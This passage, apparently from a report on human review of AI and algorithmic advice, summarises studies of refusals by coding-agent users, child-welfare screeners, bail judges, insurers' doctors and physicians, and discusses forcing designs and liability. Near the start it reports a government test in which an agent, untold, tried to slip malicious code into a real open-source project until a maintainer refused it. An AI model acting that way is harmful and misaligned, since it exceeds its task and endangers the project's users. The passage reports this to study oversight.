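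Frequent objections did not make the code secure. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that the developer saved to the project, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. But a scanning program found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in this code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. A security hole does not usually stop a program from working, so a developer who checks only whether it works will miss it.

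Careful review of finished code succeeded in one serious case. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing agents with internet access. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, although nobody had told it to, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test and found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

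The maintainer was in a good position to refuse, because the code could not enter the project without approval and leaving it out had almost no downside. Claude Code's users can also refuse, but each refusal delays work they want done. One success cannot show how often maintainers catch malicious code, because the malicious contributions they accept may never be discovered.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

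In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier contact with child welfare services. If the program predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it marks the investigation as "mandatory". A worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

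The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the program some wrong inputs, so workers had seen some wrong scores. The fault let researchers study how people responded to errors that would have been unethical to plant in real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the program should have produced. Workers chose to investigate 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake.

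The workers therefore refused 43 per cent of the wrong marks, a much higher catch rate than the testers managed with Claude Code. But they also refused 34 per cent of all marks, so the 43 per cent overstates how well they told wrong marks from right ones. Taking 34 per cent as the false-refusal rate gives a d′ of about 0.24. The true value is somewhat higher, because the 34 per cent includes refusals of wrong marks. Some refusals of correctly computed marks may also have been sensible, since the score was only one of the things workers had to consider.

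Workers did better when the program underestimated the risk. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, because social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families they visited in that range.

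Workers did not ignore the program, although they might have produced the same pattern by judging each case themselves, because their own judgement would often have agreed with a correct score. After the program arrived, they still investigated about 45 per cent of cases, but they chose different ones. Among cases that a correctly working program would have marked mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

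De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear what the caller said and look up the original records, which were often correct even when the program's inputs were wrong. The workers had also learned to do the job before the program existed. Bainbridge's work on automation suggests that workers who joined later might lack that skill. The study cannot test these explanations because every worker had the same access to information. It also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the program should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child.

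### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in an American city, who decide whether defendants go free before trial. The law requires them to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm estimates these risks and recommends release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting about 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

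To find out whether these refusals were right, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have detained, and the researchers could see how those people behaved. They used the pattern across judges to estimate how the remaining defendants would have behaved.

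They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 83 whom the algorithm rated least risky. This way, a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

On average, the judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, by overruling the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10 per cent did better. Almost 70 per cent did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

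The more accurate judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the less accurate ones, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups are a real counterpart to the two invented reviewers who each refused 300 requests. They also had similar years of experience, but the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference in accuracy seems to lie in how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. However, only about six of the 62 judges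 in the study were in the more accurate group, so their habits may not be a reliable guide for other courts.

Refusing less often is good advice for most of these judges. Forbidding all refusals would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also prevent the few judges who improve on the algorithm from doing so. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and constraining the least skilled. To identify them, a court would need the outcomes of many cases per judge as well as a count of refusals.

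Misconduct is a fair test here because preventing it was the only aim the law gave bail judges. It would be a poor test of sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and rehabilitation.

### Insurance denials signed in seconds

In some jobs, the time people spend on each decision is more informative than how often they refuse. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna, an American health insurer. Its software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures the company would pay for. When they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 at a time in about ten seconds.

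When the doctors denied patients' claims, they were accepting the software's recommendations. A refusal, in the sense used here, would have meant paying a claim that the software recommended denying. At the reported average time per denial, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple tool that checked the billing codes on common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review took place after treatment.

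If the company is right, the software may seldom have been wrong, and its mistakes would have done less harm than refusing to treat someone. But a wrong denial can still leave a patient with a bill, and the company's reply does not show that the doctors could have caught such errors. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor would almost certainly have missed a justification that appeared only in the file. The error would then have been discovered only if the patient or their own doctor challenged the denial.

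## Whether forced pauses and prompts improve refusals

If Cigna had required its doctors to spend at least a minute on each claim, they would have had time to open the patient's file but could still have left it unread. Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think during that time, usually by withholding something until they have. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that seems to fit.

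### How the designs are meant to work

| Design | What happens | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | The person records an answer before seeing the advice | They have their own view to compare with the advice, and cannot anchor on it |
| Timed wait | The advice, or the chance to act on it, comes after a delay | The person may think about the case while waiting |
| Advice on request | The advice stays hidden until the person asks for it | People may examine advice more carefully if they chose to see it |
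| Challenging questions | The system asks about the reasons for a choice or the assumptions behind a plan | The person looks for weak points they would otherwise have missed |
| Error warnings | The system marks advice that is likely to be wrong | The person can save their effort for the cases that need it |

Researchers call a program that asks challenging questions a *reflection machine*. If a doctor is about to accept a diagnosis of ALS, for example, the program might ask which of the patient's test results count against that diagnosis. It can ask this without having the correct diagnosis.

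All five designs aim to raise c, which in the earlier test for pauses is the chance that a second look catches an error. They may also change f, the chance that the person wrongly refuses good advice. An experiment that reports only how people respond to wrong advice therefore shows a design's effect on c but not on f.

### Choosing the wrong ingredient

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three of these designs using 199 online participants and pictures of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its advice and an explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs required participants to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait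 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Some participants worked without AI.

| Choosing the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people refused 52 per cent of wrong advice, up from 36 per cent when the advice appeared at once. About half of their refusals led to the right ingredient, compared with fewer than a quarter without forcing. But people without AI chose correctly on 49 per cent of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

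Accuracy over all questions rose by only 1 point. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the 19-point gain on those should have raised the total by almost 5 points. This implies that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the result as a fall in reliance on both correct and incorrect advice. The 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and may partly be chance, but false refusals are the most likely reason that overall accuracy barely improved when people caught more of the wrong advice.

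Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. People also did better against wrong advice when they trusted and liked the system less. This correlation is stronger evidence, but it could mean that people who distrust a system refuse more of its advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show which is best.

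Participants who said in a short questionnaire that they enjoy hard thinking disliked the forcing designs significantly more than the ordinary ones. They were also the only group for whom the forcing designs significantly improved complete answers, including the replacement ingredient, when the advice was wrong. If an employer made such a design optional, the people who gain most from it might be more likely to switch it off.

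### Waiting before the advice and after it

Delaying the advice gives people time to form their own view. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), people did simple visual recognition tasks with an algorithm that responded quickly or slowly. With the slower one, they followed good advice more (c rose) and bad advice somewhat less (f fell), which is a better result than in the meal experiment. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about how they and the algorithm each reached an estimate.

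Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, instead showed the advice at once and varied the time people had to respond. They trained 47 people to predict whether school students would pass or fail a class, then gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction, without letting them move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction by the AI, choosing cases that the participants should have been able to judge. Participants disagreed with 48 per cent of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had.

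Ten seconds is very little time to weigh ten facts about a student. The experiment therefore shows that hurrying people makes them more likely to accept errors, but not necessarily that a forced delay helps people who already have enough time.

Their second experiment, with 479 people, tested giving people extra time only when the AI was unsure. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Another group got the same times and was also told whether confidence was low or high. A third had about 18 seconds for every case. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

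| Group | Right despite wrong, low-confidence advice |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| About 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| 25 seconds, no label | 37.5% |
| 25 seconds and a "low confidence" label | 43.8% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. People did better when a label also told them why they had it, but no group had the label without the extra time, so the label alone might have worked just as well. Over all cases, every group that used the AI was right about 61 or 62 per cent of the time, as were people working alone. Rastogi and colleagues also noticed that people with varied times and no label disagreed more with the AI's confident predictions. They suspect that the long pauses on the AI's weakest cases made people think it was worse than it was.

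People may also judge an AI by how long it takes to answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes two opposite accounts, one in which a fast answer suggests competence and one in which a slow answer suggests care. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) found that slow responses lower people's trust in an algorithm's predictions, because they expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who equate slowness with quality may trust a slow system too much. A designer who adds a pause to give people time to think should therefore tell them so, because a message that the AI is "processing", like the one in the meal experiment, could change how they judge the advice.

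### Questions about an AI's plan

Asking reviewers the right question may matter more than asking them more questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as leaving out an essential step or including irrelevant ones.

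Some participants had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than asking one. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that relied on its users' preferences would probably have chosen the less effective question.

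A question about assumptions is useful for checking a plan because a faulty plan often rests on a misunderstanding of the task, and the user knows what the task was. It might be less helpful to a doctor reading a scan, where the difficulty is seeing what the scan shows.

Another design gives people only part of the AI's explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes tests of this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people can check a full explanation directly, for example by adding up the lengths along a path, so withholding part of it removes some of the evidence they need.

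### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested answering first in a harder situation, where a system that had worked well began to fail. In Germany, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

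Half the participants saw the advice before they heard each recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

| | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of all participants with advice | 81% | 58% |
| Participants who saw the advice first | – | 65% |
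| Participants who answered first | – | 52% |

All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the figures in the participants' column for that block are also catch rates. Participants refused 58 per cent of the wrong advice. That is better than most of the rates for wrong advice in the X-ray and mammogram experiments, but they had just seen the AI fail in about half of 20 cases.

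Answering first did not improve performance overall. The two groups changed differently across the blocks, and in the last block the group that answered first did 13 points worse. With 24 people in each group, that gap on its own could be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that answering first brought no large benefit here, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

In the group that answered before seeing the advice, the accuracy of first answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse, but participants' confidence in those answers did. In the second, third and fourth blocks, people did worse with the advice than this group did without it. Many of them must have had the right answer and given it up.

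Only six of the 48 people (12.5 per cent) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5.

In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong, which makes it hard to tell how much of that block's result came from the bad advice. However, participants who answered first saw the same mismatched picture before the advice, and their unaided accuracy held up, so the mismatch alone is unlikely to explain their mistakes. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could also have played a part. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a fall to zero, and doctors in a clinic would have more information than a recording and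 the patient's age group and sex.

The researchers collected the data from October 2023 to May 2024. They wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, so its age hardly matters, but the participants' experience matters more. Doctors who have used AI for two more years may be quicker to suspect it or more used to relying on it.

Answering first brought no clear benefit with a good AI either. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested 70 American clinicians on written cases. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first scored 82 per cent after seeing the AI's analysis. Without AI, clinicians scored 75 per cent. The difference between the two orders could be chance, although seeing the AI first led to significantly better final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone did about as well as either group,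 so most of its advice was worth taking and there was less to gain from protecting people against its errors.

The trial also revealed a problem with having clinicians answer first. The AI could see their answers and tended to repeat them. Its supposedly independent analysis included all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Doctors may therefore be reassured by an AI that is only repeating their own diagnoses. Designers can avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

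### A traffic light for diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues had shown in an earlier trial that planted errors mislead even physicians with AI training. They next tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

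In the trial registered as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half the physicians got a two-part nudge. When they opened a recommendation, they saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, which was meant to remind them that it makes mistakes. They also saw a confidence rating and a coloured light for that case. Three AI models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of their ratings set the colour.

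| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or substantial. The score covers all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three with flawed recommendations, it would be about 15 points on those, but some of it could have come from physicians who trusted sound recommendations more when they saw a green light. Physicians received both parts of the nudge together, so the trial cannot show which part worked.

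The light may be less useful against an AI's own mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors, so the three models checking the recommendations would not necessarily have made those errors themselves. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also generated the recommendations. If it makes a mistake because it learned something wrong about a disease, it may well rate that mistake highly, and models trained on similar material may do the same. The light could then turn orange, or even green, for a dangerous recommendation.

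### Why the results differ

Extra time seems to help most when people already have the information they need to find the error but would otherwise not use it. In Rastogi's first experiment, the students' records were on the screen, but 10 seconds was too short to weigh them properly. In the heart-sound experiment, both groups had to listen to the recording before giving a final answer and could replay it, so answering first added a step but no new evidence. The nudge, by contrast, gave physicians new information by rating how confident three AI models were in the recommendation they saw.

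Answering first also assumes that people will defend their answer if it is right. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the 96 per cent figure led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. This would have been a reasonable response if the figure had still been true. Let h be the physician's accuracy and a the AI's. If there are two possible answers and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

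a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table takes an invented physician who is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy of the AI | How often they disagree | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as stated) | 22% | 86% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% |
| 60% | 44% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 80% | 0% |

A physician who believes the AI's stated accuracy should defer to the AI in most disagreements, whether or not they answered first. Once the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent, they should usually keep their own answer. To make this change, the physician needs to learn that the stated figure is out of date as well as form an independent view, but they may take each disagreement as further evidence of their own poor judgement.

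The middle column suggests a better use for first answers, which is to track how often they differ from the AI's. If this physician had expected to disagree with the AI in about two of every ten cases, but disagreed in five and then eight, something would clearly have changed. Few participants noticed the decline, but software could keep count for them, and a hospital could add up the disagreements of all its doctors. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor a system across many patients.

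Stating an AI's accuracy can also make people more cautious, as the nudge was meant to do, by reminding them that the AI makes mistakes. The number needs to be true of the cases they are seeing. An average from standard tests is a poor guide to the current accuracy of a system that broke last week.

### The price of a pause

In the meal experiment, forcing corrected 19 more choices per 100 pieces of wrong advice but turned about 5 right choices into wrong ones per 100 pieces of right advice. These effects almost cancelled out because one recommendation in four was wrong. As errors become rarer, false refusals come to outnumber corrections. The next table applies the same two effects to 1,000 cases, 20 of them with wrong advice, and assumes each pause lasts 30 seconds. It compares pausing on every case with pausing only on 100 cases flagged by a hypothetical warning system, which include 12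 of the 20 errors.

| | Pause on every case | Pause on flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors corrected | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Right answers lost | 49 | 4.4 |
| Time spent waiting | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 minutes |

Pausing on every case loses about 13 right answers for each error it corrects. Even ignoring the time it takes, this would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did about 13 times as much harm as refusing a right one. With the warning system, about twice as much harm is enough. People at work would not respond exactly as the participants did to pictures of food, but when most of the advice is sound, a pause on every case will usually lose more right answers than it gains.

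Buçinca and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose using the strictest designs only where they are likely to improve the decision, which would also reduce annoyance. People using coding agents refuse fewer dangerous commands after many requests, and some switch the requests off. A compulsory question could become just as routine if it appeared before every action.

The weakness of a selective pause is that reviewers may check unflagged cases less carefully, and the invented system left eight errors unflagged. Some of these errors would be hard to catch anyway. In Rastogi's second experiment, when the AI was confident and wrong, people working without it were right only 30 per cent of the time. But a doctor who knows something the AI does not could catch a confident error, and might be less likely to look for it without a warning. Irreversible decisions should therefore get a pause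 however confident the AI is.

Answering first usually takes longer than checking an existing answer. In Everett's trial, clinicians who followed the instructions spent roughly 12 minutes per case when they answered first, compared with ten and a half when they did not. Answering first may benefit them even if their refusals are no better, because diagnosing unaided is the kind of practice that Buijsman and colleagues think people need to keep their skills. A hospital could ask for a first answer in one case out of ten, chosen at random. This would add a tenth as much time and preserve some of the practice. The hospital could still count the disagreements, although it would take longer to notice a fault.

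## What refusing costs the person who refuses

A doctor may suspect that an AI's advice is wrong and follow it anyway, because a mistake can have worse consequences for the doctor if it came from rejecting the advice than if it came from following it. Depending on the job, refusing can lead to a lawsuit, lost pay or an awkward conversation with a manager. Researchers have studied the risk of lawsuits by asking people to judge invented malpractice cases.

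### Mock juries

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment's two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. One version of the facts did not mention AI. The others varied whether an AI system had spotted what the radiologist had missed and whether jurors learned how often the system makes mistakes.

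| Version of the brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but lost about 17 percentage points more often when an AI had flagged the bleed than when no AI was used. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7 per cent of jurors sided with the plaintiff, again more than when the AI had also missed it.

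Some of the extra blame is fair, because the flag gave the radiologist a chance to look again that a doctor without AI doesn't get. But the jury hears about only the one flag that was right. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and flags 18 of those 20 along with 5 per cent of the rest. Of its 67 flags, 49 (73 per cent) are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismissed all 49 would have spared those patients further tests, and none of them would have a reason to sue.

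Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people assume that AI is always right until told otherwise. The drop from 50 to 33 per cent, which concerns a radiologist who agreed with the AI, has another possible explanation. If an AI rarely misses a bleed, one that both it and the radiologist missed was probably hard to see. For a radiologist who dismissed a flag, the useful figure is the share of flags that are false alarms, which a defence lawyer can give the jury only if somebody has measured it.

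Radiologists may also be able to protect themselves by reading the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the flag already showing, nearly 75 per cent of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. This fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the flag. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on this 22-point gap is about 11 points. In the earlier experiment, the figure was 56 per cent when no AI was used, so the second reading may remove most of the extra blame, although the two experiments used different jurors.

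A radiologist may have a legal reason to read a scan before seeing the AI's result, even where this does little for the patient. When physicians classified heart sounds, answering before they saw the AI's answer brought no clear gain in accuracy. Reading first also takes time, and a radiologist who is short of it can avoid the legal risk by accepting the AI's flag and ordering another scan. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays through higher healthcare costs.

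### Refusing a recommended treatment

The risk looks smaller when the AI recommends a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told roughly 2,000 American adults about a doctor who consulted an AI on the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

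In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants in 2023 and extended it to Germany. They included German physicians as well as the German public because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Dose given | AI's advice | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German physicians | German public |
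|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual (refused) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual (accepted) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard (refused) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Among Americans in 2020, the penalty was 1.22 points for either dose. By 2023 it was 0.42 points, which is still statistically significant. In Germany it was significant for only one of the two doses in each group. The American decline is surprising because Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept the AI's advice would grow as AI became more common. However, two surveys cannot establish a trend, and AI has spread a good deal since 2023.

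A doctor who rejects an AI's unusual dose and gives the standard one has done what most colleagues would do. In the later experiment, all three groups judged this about as reasonable as accepting the unusual dose. Doctors therefore seem to have little legal reason to accept an unusual recommendation, but giving standard care protects them less than it does when the AI also recommends it.

In all of these experiments, the patient had already been harmed. A doctor's overall risk also depends on how likely harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out, and a doctor who correctly refuses a dangerous dose prevents both the injury and the lawsuit. The participants also judged alone, without the opposing expert witnesses they would hear at a real trial, and most malpractice cases settle before they reach a jury. But lawyers negotiate settlements with a jury's likely verdict in mind, and doctors may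 act on their fear of liability. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians worried about their legal position if their own assessment differed from the AI's. One expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would be at fault if the patient then died by suicide.

### Who should be responsible

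Christopher Myers and two co-authors argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that doctors carry too much of this responsibility. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises their case. Hospitals expect doctors to reduce errors by relying on AI, but also to know when to override it, although nothing in the system shows when it is unreliable. The article cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. It attributes this to a belief that the human operator controls the technology, so responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator". Elish makes a similar argument about misplaced blame.

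A doctor's right to refuse an AI's advice can shift liability away from the tool's developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A radiologist who can see the scan has some control over the result, but a doctor has much less if the AI has used an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. Doctors could also be negligent for ignoring a tool once it becomes part of standard care, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

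The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to change who pays when AI harms patients. Its October 2026 framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's legal losses. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

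### What a shield would do to refusals

A shield could make doctors refuse more or less often, depending on which mistakes it covers. By the earlier test, refusing is better for the patient if q, the chance that the advice is wrong, is above B/(L + B), where L is the loss from following wrong advice and B the benefit of following right advice. A doctor who also considers their own position would add J, the expected personal cost of wrongly refusing, and K, the expected personal cost of wrongly accepting. The doctor then refuses only if

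q > (B + J) / (L + K + B + J)

In this invented example, L and B are both 10.

| Legal position | J | K | Doctor refuses when the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable either way, but more for refusing | 15 | 10 | 56% |
| Shield for accepting only | 15 | 0 | 71% |
| Shield for accepting and refusing | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose a doctor thinks the advice is 60 per cent likely to be wrong. The patient would be better off if the doctor refused it, and in the first and third rows the doctor would refuse. In the second, the doctor would follow advice that is probably wrong, because only refusing carries a legal risk. The AMA's proposal, as Bettelheim describes it, could have this effect. It covers injuries caused by AI products, but when a doctor refuses correct advice, the harm comes from the doctor's decision. To prevent this, legislators would have to cover reasonable refusals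 explicitly.

Even a legal shield for both has a drawback, because it removes one reason for the doctor to open the file and estimate q, which the formula assumes the doctor has already done. Doctors have other reasons to be careful, including concern for their patients, but a tired doctor with no legal risk might check less. The mock-jury studies measured what jurors think, so they cannot show how doctors would respond.

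Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting only doctors who had examined the case themselves and recorded why they accepted or refused the advice. The jurors in the double-reading experiment already tended to make a similar distinction. The condition would be weak if doctors could meet it with a stock phrase in their notes. The AMA's demand for performance data seems useful whether or not the law protects doctors, because doctors need the data to estimate q and jurors need it to judge doctors fairly. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

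### Stop-work authority and the stop cord

In hazardous industries such as oil and construction, where stopping work can be expensive, many companies give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe, and promise not to punish anyone for using it. American law gives narrower protection. In 1974, two workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen that a colleague had fallen through to his death less than two weeks earlier. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that forbids employers to retaliate against workers who reasonably refuse a task for fear of death or serious injury when there is no time to fix the danger through the usual channels.

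That protection helps most when the danger is obvious, and the danger in an unfamiliar recommendation from a program rarely is. The stop cord in Toyota's car plants works for smaller doubts. A worker who notices a possible problem can pull the cord without being sure that anything is wrong, and a team leader comes to help. If they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, the line stops. By contrast, the military reportedly missed a note identifying the school in Minab, and the strike went ahead.

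### Abandoned landings

Airline pilots have the authority to abandon a landing and rules that tell them when they must. If an aircraft is not *stable* as it nears the runway, for example because it is too fast or too high, the crew should climb away instead of landing, a manoeuvre called a *go-around*. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around.

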